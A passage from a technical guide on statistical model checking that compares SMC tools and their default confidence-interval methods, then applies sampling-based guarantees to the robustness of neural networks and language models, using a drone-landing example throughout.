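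Their case study is an open-pit mine in which a dispatcher sends trucks to shovels and dumps, aiming to move as much material as possible in one shift. They searched for the best and worst dispatching rules in seven versions of the mine, with 4 to 80 trucks.

Random dispatching produced loads close to the highest that any method found, although scheduler sampling did better by a statistically significant margin in every version. The lowest loads found were much further from the random result, so an analyst who used a tool's random default to estimate the worst case would have been far too optimistic. Using ten times as many runs and schedulers made little difference. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, mostly did about as well as random dispatching, but it ran out of memory on the large versions when given three million training runs.

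Nobody knows how close these results are to the optimum. An exhaustive checker ran out of memory on the four largest versions, even for a simpler question than the one about a full shift.

The choice of observable variables strongly affected the trees. For a mine with five trucks, one shovel and two dumps, the scheduler that could observe everything produced a tree with 269 nodes, some of which tested an internal program counter that should have been irrelevant. With a few well-chosen variables, the tree had three nodes and sent every truck to the nearest dump.

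### Learning the probabilities instead

Instead of sampling schedulers, a checker can learn the transition probabilities with the kind of procedure described in the section on stopping early. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives a version that splits δ over its rounds. In each round, the program turns the counts of observed transitions into confidence intervals. The result is an interval MDP, a model with ranges in place of exact probabilities, which the program solves to get a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable p.

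In their example, an action leads to the goal or to failure with equal probability, but the program is not given these probabilities. After five tries with one success, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.48. The probability of failure is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of success is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the program can narrow the range to roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

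With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the best p over all schedulers. A search for the worst case works the same way, so this method, unlike scheduler sampling, can show that the drone meets the requirement in every wind.

The program must be able to recognise states it has visited before, and it needs a lower limit on the transition probabilities, as Daca and colleagues' method for unbounded properties does. It does much better if it is also given the number of next states each action can lead to, because it can then detect when it has seen them all. Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 models. The final interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16 models with the extra information but on only six without it, and on five the version without it produced no useful result. Even without the extra information, the program was a great improvement on an earlier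 algorithm, which would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps on a model with 272 states before updating its bounds for the first time.

Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples further. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson interval reduced it by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.44. A larger reduction came from not estimating probabilities that cannot affect the answer. An action with one possible result needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one, since the probabilities add up to 1. If the scheduler can move freely among a group of states, all of them have the same best p, so only the ways out of the group matter. The program can also merge a state that has only one way in with the step before it. If every path from a state leads to failure, the program can ignore everything that happens there.

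To measure the effect, they ran the older method on a fixed set of samples, then found how few of those samples the improved method needed for an interval at least as narrow. The table shows five of their nine cases.

| Model | Interval width | Samples, older method | Samples, improved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address protocol with deadline | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 | 134-fold |
| Network address protocol | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 | 79-fold |
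| Pac-Man | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 | 16-fold |
| Wireless network with deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14-fold |
| FireWire with deadline | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2-fold |

The saving exceeded a factor of ten in six of the nine cases and reached two orders of magnitude in one. But some of these intervals are too wide to be useful. In the wireless model, a 14-fold saving produced an interval of width 0.91 sooner, but an interval that wide barely narrows the range of possible values for p.

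Storing the counts also takes memory, which usually grows in proportion to the number of states and actions rather than the square of the number of states, because most actions have only a few possible results. Scheduler sampling stores only the seed and the current hash. The drone almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the counts never build up, and a grid would have too many states to store. The engineers can still use seeds to search for a bad wind. If they find none, they have no guarantee that covers every wind, and they need to agree with the buyer on a distribution of winds before they can report a single p.

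## Choosing a tool and checking its settings

Once the engineers and the buyer have agreed on a distribution of winds, the sampling loop takes only a few lines of code. Several general tools provide the loop, a property language and a default statistical method, but in many tools that default is unsound. No tool can make up for an unsuitable simulator. Reijsbergen and colleagues point out that the runs must follow a well-defined probability distribution, every run and its check must end in finite time, and a fixed rule must settle any choices the model leaves open.

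### Eight tools compared

The last two columns of the table give each tool's default method for estimating a probability, first when the user fixes the number of runs and then when the user sets the half-width ε. Both columns come from the 2025 survey by Budde and colleagues.

| Tool | Model | Properties | Open choices | Default, runs fixed | Default, ε set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPPAAL SMC | Timed automata with random delays | Bounded by time, cost or steps | Random, by built-in rules | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Sequential Clopper-Pearson |
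| Plasma Lab | Plug-in simulators | Bounded temporal logic | Can search over schedulers | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| MultiVeStA | An existing simulator | Averages of any reported number, at set times or in the long run | Left to the simulator | None | Chow-Robbins |
| modes 3.1.281 | Modest or JANI models | Reaching a goal, and rewards, with or without a bound | Random, or a search over schedulers | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, runs calculated in advance (sound) |
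| PRISM | Markov chains in PRISM's language | Probabilities and rewards | Uniformly random | Student's t | Sequential Student's t |
| COSMOS | Stochastic Petri nets | HASL, a language based on automata | Random, by weights in the net | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Chow-Robbins |
| SBIP | Markov and semi-Markov processes in the BIP language | Bounded linear and metric temporal logic | Uniformly random | Normal (Wald) | Okamoto (sound) |
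| SMC Storm | JANI models | Bounded probabilities and rewards | Uniformly random | None | Chen |

A timed automaton is an automaton with clocks, and a Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. Student's t interval is similar to the Wald interval but slightly wider. JANI is a format for exchanging models between tools, so engineers can run the same model in two tools and compare the results. CONVINCE's *The User Interface* documents SCAN, a newer checker that also reads JANI. The model and property entries for SBIP are based on material from Verimag, a French laboratory that works on the tool.

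PRISM stops each run after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided. At 100 steps a second, a 60-second landing fits within this limit, but a two-minute flight does not.

UPPAAL SMC needs particular care because it makes a random choice wherever the model leaves one open. *Uppaal SMC tutorial* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2015) gives the rules. If a component may wait up to some time limit, its delay is uniform over the permitted range. If it may wait forever, the delay is exponential, with a rate that the user supplies. When several components could act, each draws a delay and the one with the shortest delay acts. In one of the tutorial's examples, one component must act within 1 time unit and another within 2, so the one with the shorter limit acts first with probability 0.75. An engineer who writes that a gust comes "within ten seconds", meaning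 that nobody knows when, gets a gust that is equally likely at every moment in that period. Modes and Plasma Lab can instead search over schedulers with the seed method of the previous section.

### Which defaults are sound

Budde and colleagues covered 11 tools, including three that are not in the table (C-SMC, FIG and HYPEG) and an older version of modes. Eight tools let the user fix the number of runs. Five of them use a sound method, but for three that method is the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten tools let the user set ε, but only Plasma Lab and SBIP do so soundly, both with the Okamoto bound. Six of the other eight stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, which is unsound, and the remaining two use Chen's unproven rule.

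The shortfall appears on ordinary models. When the user sets ε, MultiVeStA, COSMOS and SMC Storm default to Chow-Robbins for reward problems. On Budde and colleagues' 44 reward benchmarks, its coverage was below the nominal 0.95 in 24 cases, and in 16 of those the shortfall was too large to be due to chance. The lowest coverage was 0.723. Student's t, PRISM's default, did better with a fixed 1,000 runs, but its coverage still fell as low as 0.902. Hoeffding's inequality is sound but slow. With ε set, it failed to finish within ten minutes on 39 of the 44 problems.

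For five tools, Budde and colleagues tested a recent version or read its documentation: FIG 1.3, modes 3.1.265, PRISM 4.8.1, UPPAAL 5.0.0 and Plasma Lab 1.4.4. For the other six they relied on the published tool papers, so the entries for MultiVeStA, COSMOS, SBIP and SMC Storm may be out of date.

The default statistical methods in modes changed twice within a few releases. Version 3.1.265 used the Okamoto bound when the user fixed the number of runs and Chen's rule when the user set ε. Version 3.1.273 switched to the Wilson interval with continuity correction, and 3.1.281 switched to Clopper-Pearson. An extended version of the survey by Budde and colleagues covers 3.1.273 and the published version covers 3.1.281, so their tables differ although both are correct. Because of these changes, a report that gives only the name "modes" doesn't identify the method used.

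UPPAAL's default has not changed since the survey. Its documentation page *Confidence Intervals* still describes sequential Clopper-Pearson. The recent literature on MultiVeStA doesn't mention a sound stopping rule either. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) describes the tool as running the minimum number of simulations that guarantees an interval of the requested width. If MultiVeStA still stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, as the survey found, the confidence level is only approximate.

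Users can often avoid an unsound default. In UPPAAL and COSMOS, they can do this by fixing the number of runs. PRISM offers four methods, one of which, APMC, uses the Okamoto bound. For APMC, the user enters two of ε, δ and the number of runs, and PRISM calculates the third.

### A query in UPPAAL SMC

David and colleagues model several trains that approach a bridge with a single track. A controller stops trains while the bridge is occupied, and each crossing takes between 3 and 5 time units. This query estimates the probability that train 0 is on the bridge at some point in the first 100 time units:

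`Pr[<=100](<> Train(0).Cross)`

The square brackets contain the time bound, and `<>` means "eventually". The user enters the precision settings in the options menu, not in the query. There, ε is the half-width and α is the allowed error probability, which earlier sections call δ. Both ε and α are 0.05 by default.

In the tutorial, UPPAAL returned the interval from 0.502 to 0.602 after 383 runs. For train 5, which arrives six times as often, it returned 0.903 to 1 after 36 runs. The lower limit is 0.025^(1/36), the Clopper-Pearson limit when all 36 runs succeed.

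To use UPPAAL for the drone, the engineers would have to model it as automata, with differential equations for the physics and a function for the network. The landing formula then translates almost directly, because UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* allows "until" in a probability query:

`Pr[<=60](!contact U (contact && d <= 0.5 && v <= 1 && a <= 10))`

With the tutorial's settings, a drone that never failed would also get an interval from 0.903 to 1, which is too wide to show whether it meets a threshold of 0.99. The current documentation gives 72 runs for probabilities this close to 0 or 1, which raises the lower limit only to 0.95. Writing `[<=60; 10000]` in the brackets fixes the number of runs at 10,000, which makes the interval sound and narrow enough to be useful.

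Adding `>= 0.99` at the end of the query turns it into a threshold question, which UPPAAL answers with Wald's test. The user then enters the distances from θ to the two ends of the indifference region in the options menu. The drone's region runs from 0.985 to 0.995, so both distances are 0.005. If the upper distance were 0.01, p₀ would be 1, and the test would reject the drone at its first failed landing.

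The two error limits are also easy to confuse. David and colleagues define α as the probability of accepting a system that misses the threshold, which Younes and Simmons call β. UPPAAL's *Options Menu* describes α as the probability of a false positive and of a Type I error. For the hypothesis p ≥ θ, a Type I error would mean rejecting a system that meets the threshold. Setting both limits to the stricter value avoids the problem.

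UPPAAL can also plot the probability of a safe landing against time. According to UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements*, the confidence level in these plots applies to one histogram bar at a time, so it doesn't cover a statement about the whole curve.

### A query in MultiVeStA

MultiVeStA attaches to an existing simulator written in Java, C or Python, and handles the seeds, the query and the stopping rule. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026), for example, applies it to an economic simulation.

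The query is a small recursive program. In outline, the one for the drone is:

```
landing() = if contact or time >= 60 then success else # landing() fi;
eval E[ landing() ];
```

The `#` moves the simulation forward by one step. The query returns `success` at first contact or after 60 seconds, so the time bound is part of the query. The simulator must set `success` to 1 if the drone is in contact and within its limits, and to 0 otherwise. `E` denotes the average over all runs, which is p.

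The user sets the precision with α and δ, where δ is the full width of the confidence interval, not the error budget. *A framework for quantitative modeling and analysis of highly (re)configurable systems* (2017) explains that the true value lies within δ/2 of the estimate with probability 1 − α, so a half-width of 0.01 requires δ = 0.02. *White-box validation of quantitative product lines by statistical model checking* (2024) sets both α and δ to 0.05 to get 95% intervals of width at most 0.05, or 0.025 on either side of the estimate.

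A tool for the specification language Maude uses the same query language as MultiVeStA, but its manual defines δ as the interval's radius, where MultiVeStA uses the full width. Copying δ = 0.02 from MultiVeStA to the Maude tool therefore makes the interval twice as wide as intended. Copying a value in the other direction makes the interval half as wide and requires about four times as many runs.

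The output is an estimate, its interval and the number of simulations. One query can cover many quantities or points in time. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) explains that MultiVeStA reuses the same simulations for all of them but analyses each one separately. If the engineers plot the fraction of drones that have landed by the end of each second for 60 seconds, with a 95% interval at each point, up to about three of the 60 intervals will miss the true value on average.

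The Chow-Robbins rule works poorly for a reliable drone, because the Wald interval has zero width until a landing fails. Even if the first check came after 20 landings, the test of a drone with a p of 0.98 would stop at that check 67% of the time, with an estimate of exactly 1. Engineers who use MultiVeStA for such a drone need to set a much larger minimum number of runs, or save the individual outcomes of a fixed number of runs and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval themselves.

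### Validating a set-up

Engineers can test a tool and its settings on a system whose p they already know.

1. Build a model with a known answer. The simplest is a single random step that succeeds with probability 0.99.
2. Enter the settings planned for the real system.
3. Run the whole analysis many times with different seeds, and save every interval. In UPPAAL, a script can do this with `verifyta`, the command-line version of the checker.
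4. Divide the number of intervals that contain p by the number of repetitions. This is the measured coverage.
5. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the coverage itself. If it lies entirely below the stated level, reject the set-up.
6. Repeat the test for other values of p near the threshold, because coverage depends on p.

Budde and colleagues built this test into modes for their 44 benchmarks. Where no reference answer existed, they estimated one from 5 million runs.

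Small shortfalls in coverage take many repetitions to detect. At a stated level of 95%, about five intervals in 100 should miss, but under the rule in step 5 even ten misses would not be enough to reject the set-up. Sequential Clopper-Pearson with a half-width of 0.01 misses about 6% of the time when p is 0.979. It would miss about 60 times in 1,000 repetitions, which is below the roughly 65 misses needed to reject it, and about 300 times in 5,000, which is above the roughly 280 needed. Running 5,000 repetitions is practical for a simulated coin but not for the drone's physics simulator.

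*Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Nimal, 2010) used this kind of test while adding statistical methods to PRISM, which can also calculate the exact answer for a small model. Nimal estimated a probability in a model of a polling system 100 times, with a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The Student's t method missed the exact answer about as often as expected at that confidence level. It used fewer than 9,200 runs per estimate, about half as many as the Okamoto bound needs. But 100 repetitions on one model can't rule out that the true confidence level is a few percentage points below 95%, and they don't show how the method performs for probabilities close to 1.

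A simulated coin tests only the statistics. To test the rest of the set-up, the engineers can switch off the wind and noise in the drone's simulator, confirm that every landing succeeds, and then make the simulator cut the motors on a random 1% of flights. The true p is now 0.99, and each result depends on the real monitor, seeds and counting code. Large faults show up quickly. For example, if ten machines shared a seed and repeated the same 1,000 landings, as in the earlier example, only about 46% of the 95% intervals would contain p, so about 11 of 20 intervals would miss it instead of one.

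### What decides the choice

The choice of tool usually depends on whether a simulator already exists. Rewriting a simulator in a tool's own language produces a second model that may behave differently from the first, as the conflicting estimates for the fuel controller suggest. For the drone, this favours keeping the existing simulator and connecting it to MultiVeStA or to Plasma Lab through a plug-in, or writing a short program that runs a fixed number of landings and computes the Clopper-Pearson interval. PyDSMC, MoGym and VerifAI are alternatives designed for learned controllers.

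If there is no existing simulator, the choice of tool depends more on the kind of system. UPPAAL suits systems where the result depends on delays and deadlines, such as how long a controller takes to stop a train. Modes is better when the model leaves some choices unresolved, because it can search over schedulers and its current defaults are sound. PRISM is convenient for Markov chains because the same model file works for both exact and statistical checking.

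Running simulations in parallel is important when they are slow. MultiVeStA uses a client-server design to distribute simulations across machines. UPPAAL has had a distributed version since 2011, but it may compute statistics differently from the ordinary version. According to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, the 2013 switch from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound to Clopper-Pearson did not apply to the distributed version.

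Maintenance varies widely. For Plasma Lab, Budde and colleagues had to use a 2019 copy of the documentation from the Web Archive. UPPAAL's last major release, 5.0.0, dates from June 2023. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* offers a research build from May 2026, but that build is based on a test version from December 2023. At least three studies still used MultiVeStA in 2026.

New releases can also change results. A 2011 release of UPPAAL fixed a fault in the random number generator that the previous release had introduced, and a test version of 5.0.0 fixed the way some queries counted successful runs. Version 5.0.0 also solves differential equations with an adaptive method, whereas most earlier versions used fixed time steps, so the same drone model could have a slightly different p after an upgrade. Engineers should record the exact version with every result and repeat the validation whenever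 they change versions.

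## Measuring how often a classifier or language model fails

Suppose the drone finds its pad with a camera and a second network, a classifier that labels each image "pad" or "no pad". A run is now a single image, and the monitor compares the network's label with the correct one. For a language model, a run is one prompt and one response. The engineers count failures as before, but they have to decide what to draw at random, and with language models the monitor makes mistakes.

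### One image or many

For a single photograph of the pad, worst-case robustness means that no change up to a given size alters the classifier's label. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label stays correct when the change is drawn from a stated distribution, such as random camera noise. A classifier fails the worst-case test if even one change within the size limit alters the label, however high its probabilistic robustness.

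One can summarise probabilistic robustness over a population of photographs by its average or by the share of photographs for which it reaches a threshold, such as 0.999. If the classifier misclassifies every noisy copy of one photograph in 100 and no copies of the others, both measures are 0.99. If it misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of every photograph, the average is still 0.99, but the share is zero.

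*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to unintended corruption such as blur, rain, snow and changes in brightness. Researchers usually study attacks with worst-case methods and corruption with test sets.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions of robustness are too strong for networks that nobody is attacking. In the extreme case, the definition requires robustness at every possible input. No classifier that uses two labels can meet this requirement, because two nearly identical images on either side of the boundary between the labels are classified differently. The paper instead requires that when two inputs drawn independently from the real-world distribution are close together, their outputs are also close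 with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is hard to estimate by direct sampling, because two photographs drawn independently are almost never nearly identical. Their algorithm first computes regions that contain all the violating pairs, then uses importance sampling inside them. They had not yet tried it on real networks.

### Why 100,000 tests can be worth only 100

Suppose the engineers take 100 random photographs of pads, make 1,000 noisy copies of each, and find 5,000 errors in the 100,000 results, all from five photographs taken in deep shadow on which the classifier always fails. Five bad photographs in 100 give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the failure rate. Treating the 100,000 results as independent draws would give 4.9% to 5.1%, which is too narrow because copies of the same photograph tend to fail together.

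The loss depends on how much the photographs differ. Let M be the number of photographs, K the number of copies of each, and ρ the share of the variance in the outcomes that comes from differences between photographs. For estimating the average failure rate, the results are worth about as much as

MK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent draws.

| ρ | Independent draws that 100 × 1,000 results are worth |
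|---|---|
| 0 (all photographs equally hard) | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 1 (each photograph always or never fails) | 100 |

The engineers don't know ρ, so they need an analysis that is valid for any value. The simplest way to estimate the average failure rate is to take as many photographs as possible, make one noisy copy of each, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. If they have only 100 photographs, they can pick one copy of each at random and analyse those 100 results.

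A common alternative is to compute a failure rate for each photograph and apply a normal approximation to the 100 rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such intervals on simulated language-model evaluations, where questions can come in related groups. With little data, neither the ordinary interval nor the group-adjusted one contained the true value at the stated rate. In one comparison with 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for independent questions.

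The 1,000 copies are more useful for estimating the share of photographs on which the classifier is reliable. A photograph passes if the classifier labels all its copies correctly.

1. A photograph with a failure rate of 0.003 or more passes with probability at most 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05.
2. Let g be the share of photographs with a lower failure rate. A random photograph then passes with probability at most g + 0.05(1 − g).
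3. If all 100 photographs pass, the probability of passing is at least 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705, with 95% confidence.
4. So g is at least (0.9705 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.969.

The engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on fewer than 0.3% of noisy copies for at least 96.9% of photographs. Testing more copies of each photograph would lower the 0.3%, but raising the 96.9% by much would require more photographs. The photographs must also be drawn independently. A hundred frames from one flight share the same pad, light and weather, so they may provide little more evidence than one photograph.

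### Testing a failure limit around one image

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that tests whether the failure rate q around one image is at or below a limit. The user sets the limit, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If q is at or below the limit, PROVERO answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If q is above the limit by more than η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither guarantee applies when q is between these two ranges, which is an indifference region like the one in Wald's test.

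PROVERO tries cheap tests first.

1. It takes the range from 0 to the limit and draws enough noisy images to tell a q at one end from a q at the other. If failures are rare enough, it answers "yes".
2. It does the same for the range from the limit plus η up to 1. If failures are common enough, it answers "no".
3. Otherwise it halves both ranges, keeping the ends nearest the limit, and tries again with larger samples.
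4. When both ranges are as narrow as η, a final test compares the limit with the limit plus η.

The largest possible number of tests is known in advance, so each gets an equal share of δ.

With a limit of 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, checking a network whose true q is 0.3 takes 4,246 samples. Baluta and colleagues compare this with 55 million for plain estimation, but they use a loose formula, and the Okamoto bound reduces that figure to about 10.6 million. Wald's test would need about 2,100 samples on average.

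Exact binomial calculations can also require fewer samples than PROVERO when failures are rare. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO took 80,424 samples per image on average. A single sampling plan that takes about 10,550 samples and passes the image if at most four are failures has the same guarantees. PROVERO needs more samples because it uses Chernoff bounds and divides δ among its tests.

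The experiments show that sampling scales to large networks. Baluta and colleagues tested 33 networks for handwritten digits and five for photographs, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases, within 600 seconds per image for digits and 2,000 for photographs. The worst-case verifier ERAN timed out on all five large networks. On the small ones, it was inconclusive for more than half the images once perturbations exceeded 0.05 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. However, ERAN checks a stronger property than PROVERO does, since it must prove that no perturbation causes an error rather than that few do.

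### Probability bounds without sampling

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the same kind of probability without sampling. Some worst-case verifiers find two linear functions of the pixels that bound the classifier's margin, the correct label's score minus a rival's, from below and above. These bounds hold for every image whose pixels all lie within r of the original. If the lower function stays above zero under random noise with probability 0.9999, the correct label beats the rival with at least that probability.

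The distribution of a linear function is easy to bound. Let μ be the lower function's value at the original image and ‖A‖ the length of its vector of pixel weights. For independent, symmetric noise of at most r per pixel, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(the correct label wins) ≥ 1 − e^(−μ² / (2r²‖A‖²))

In the worst case, every pixel change reduces the margin, whereas random changes largely cancel out. For a purely linear classifier with 784 equally important pixels, accepting a failure probability of 0.0001 would make the permitted r 6.5 times as large. The gains for real networks were much smaller, because the linear functions fit less well as r grows. The permitted r rose by 79%, from 0.0275 to 0.0491, for a network with two layers of 20 neurons, and by 11% for one with seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

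In the terms used here, the 99.99% is a lower bound on p with no sampling error, although Weng and colleagues call it a confidence level. Sampling would need nearly 30,000 runs without a failure to support the same bound at 95% confidence. PROVEN, however, needs the network's weights and a verifier that can handle the network.

Its results for normally distributed noise are weaker. Weng and colleagues limit the noise so that 99.7% of it stays within r, but the three-standard-deviation rule they use gives this figure for a single pixel. With 784 independent pixels, all stay within r only about 12% of the time. The rest of the time, the linear functions may not enclose the margin.

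### Random weights, worst-case inputs

Sampling can also be combined with a worst-case check. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so each draw of the weights gives an ordinary network. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) repeatedly draw a set of weights and run a verifier on the resulting network to check whether any input in a given region changes the prediction. They use the results to estimate the probability, over the weights, that such an input exists.

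Each draw requires a full verification, which takes a lot of computation, so Cardelli and colleagues use a sequential version of Massart's bound developed by Jegourel and colleagues. With the half-width and error probability both set to 0.075, the Okamoto bound requires 292 draws. The sequential method needs at most 171 draws once the interval lies entirely below 0.1, and at most 181 once it lies entirely above 0.9.

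The method's proof has the gap noted earlier. A fixed-size sample with the Clopper-Pearson interval would avoid the gap and need fewer draws, since about 155 are enough for any probability.

The experiments compared three standard ways of approximating the distribution over weights. The networks had similar accuracy but different robustness. As the region grew, the estimated probability jumped sharply between 0 and 1 with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes the least computation to sample, as if the weights were hardly random, but changed smoothly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape.

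The verifier could handle only a small patch of each image. For whole images, including traffic signs, Cardelli and colleagues replaced it with two known attacks. A network then counts as robust if the attack fails. Because a stronger attack might succeed, the robustness estimates can be too high.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove a worst-case result for a modified version of a classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can shift the image without changing that label.

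Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p_A is above 0.5, the smoothed label stays the same for every shift shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof is based on the least robust network with the given p_A, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Shifting the image by a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability of the winning label from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The label keeps its majority as long as this probability is above 0.5, which is true when d is less than R. Any other network with the same p_A is at least as robust, so the proof applies to networks of any size or design.

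Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p_A, with δ = 0.001.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, put it into the formula and report the radius. Otherwise report no result.

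Step 2 uses new copies so that the choice of label does not bias the count. The reported radius is then too large with probability at most 0.001.

| Votes out of 100,000 | Lower limit for p_A | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 3.00σ |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 3.81σ, and extra votes increase it only slowly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million. The practical way to get a larger radius is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

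The results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show this drawback. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the range each.

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct with a certificate | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

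(The paper also lists σ = 0.5 for a radius of 2. That must be a mistake, because the largest possible radius with that noise and 100,000 votes is 1.9.)

These percentages come from 500 photographs, so the 95% interval for the 49% figure is about 45% to 53%. The 50 million votes make each photograph's certificate more precise but do not narrow this interval.

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting a label is faster because 100 noisy copies are usually enough. Prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of photographs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) called smoothing the strongest certification method at the time and its slowness the main weakness. The drone's engineers would have to run the vote on every camera frame in flight, because the certificate does not cover the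 original network.

### Language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to harmful prompts that an attacker disguises by replacing some of the text or adding a suffix. It draws a million random versions of each prompt, counts how many a detector still flags as harmful, and bases the certificate on a one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson limit. Computing all the certificates, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. The 99% applies to each prompt separately, as the paper points out, so the probability that all 50 certificates in a configuration are right could be as low as 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

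Measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use takes less work. Engineers define a distribution of prompts, draw one response to each of n random prompts, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues issue certificates of this kind for distributions of prompts. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts would again be clustered, because some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a failure.

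*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computed 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of harmful output at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In one case no harmful output appeared, so the lower limit was zero, which the paper describes as a shortcoming. The upper limit is more useful for safety, and it is about 5.3/n after n harmless outputs. The paper also describes the way the limits jump as samples arrive as a problem. These jumps are unavoidable when failures are rare, since a single harmful output after many harmless ones raises both limits at once.

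Sampling is unnecessary if engineers can read the model's word probabilities and the outputs are short. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* unrolls a model's output for each input into a Markov chain and calculates the exact probability of a valid output on that chain. The chain omits continuations with a probability below 0.5%, so the result for the model itself is an interval. If valid outputs in the chain have a total probability of 0.974 and the omitted branches account for the other 0.026, the model's true probability of a valid output is between 0.974 and 1.

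The paper then counts the inputs whose lower limit reaches a threshold. It first tests a small model that plans how to manufacture parts, and each plan must put shaping before finishing. The table compares the usual accuracy score with the share of parts for which the model has at least a 0.9 probability of ordering the steps correctly.

| Share of data used for training | Accuracy on test parts | Share of parts reaching 0.9 |
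|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy reflects only the model's most likely plan, but the low shares do not prove that the model often gets the order wrong. From 10% training onwards, the chains contained no misordered plans, and the shares are low because too much probability lies in the omitted branches. Those branches could also contain violations, so finding none in the chain does not prove that the model never produces one.

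The exact calculation removes the sampling error for each input, but not the error from the choice of inputs. The 97.1% comes from 4,312 test parts, and the paper gives it without a confidence interval. If the parts are treated as a random sample, the interval is roughly 96.6% to 97.6%.

The second test used a larger model, with 87 million parameters, that writes chemical formulas. The chains averaged 13,150 states, and each prompt took nearly nine minutes. Both tests stopped after 20 steps, so sampling is still the better choice for long answers from a general-purpose chatbot.

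### When the grader makes mistakes

The drone's monitor compares numbers with limits, but deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement. The grader is often another language model. Let a be the probability that it flags a harmless response and m the probability that it misses a harmful one. If q is the true failure rate, the grader flags a share of

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a

Suppose the true failure rate q is 0.001, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags a fraction a = 0.01 of harmless responses. The measured rate is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011, which is 11 times too high. About 10 in every 11 flagged responses are harmless. Grading more responses doesn't correct the error, because it only narrows the confidence interval around 0.011. A model that never failed would have a measured rate of 0.010, so the measurement barely distinguishes it from this one.

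Solving the formula for q gives a correction:

q = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − m)

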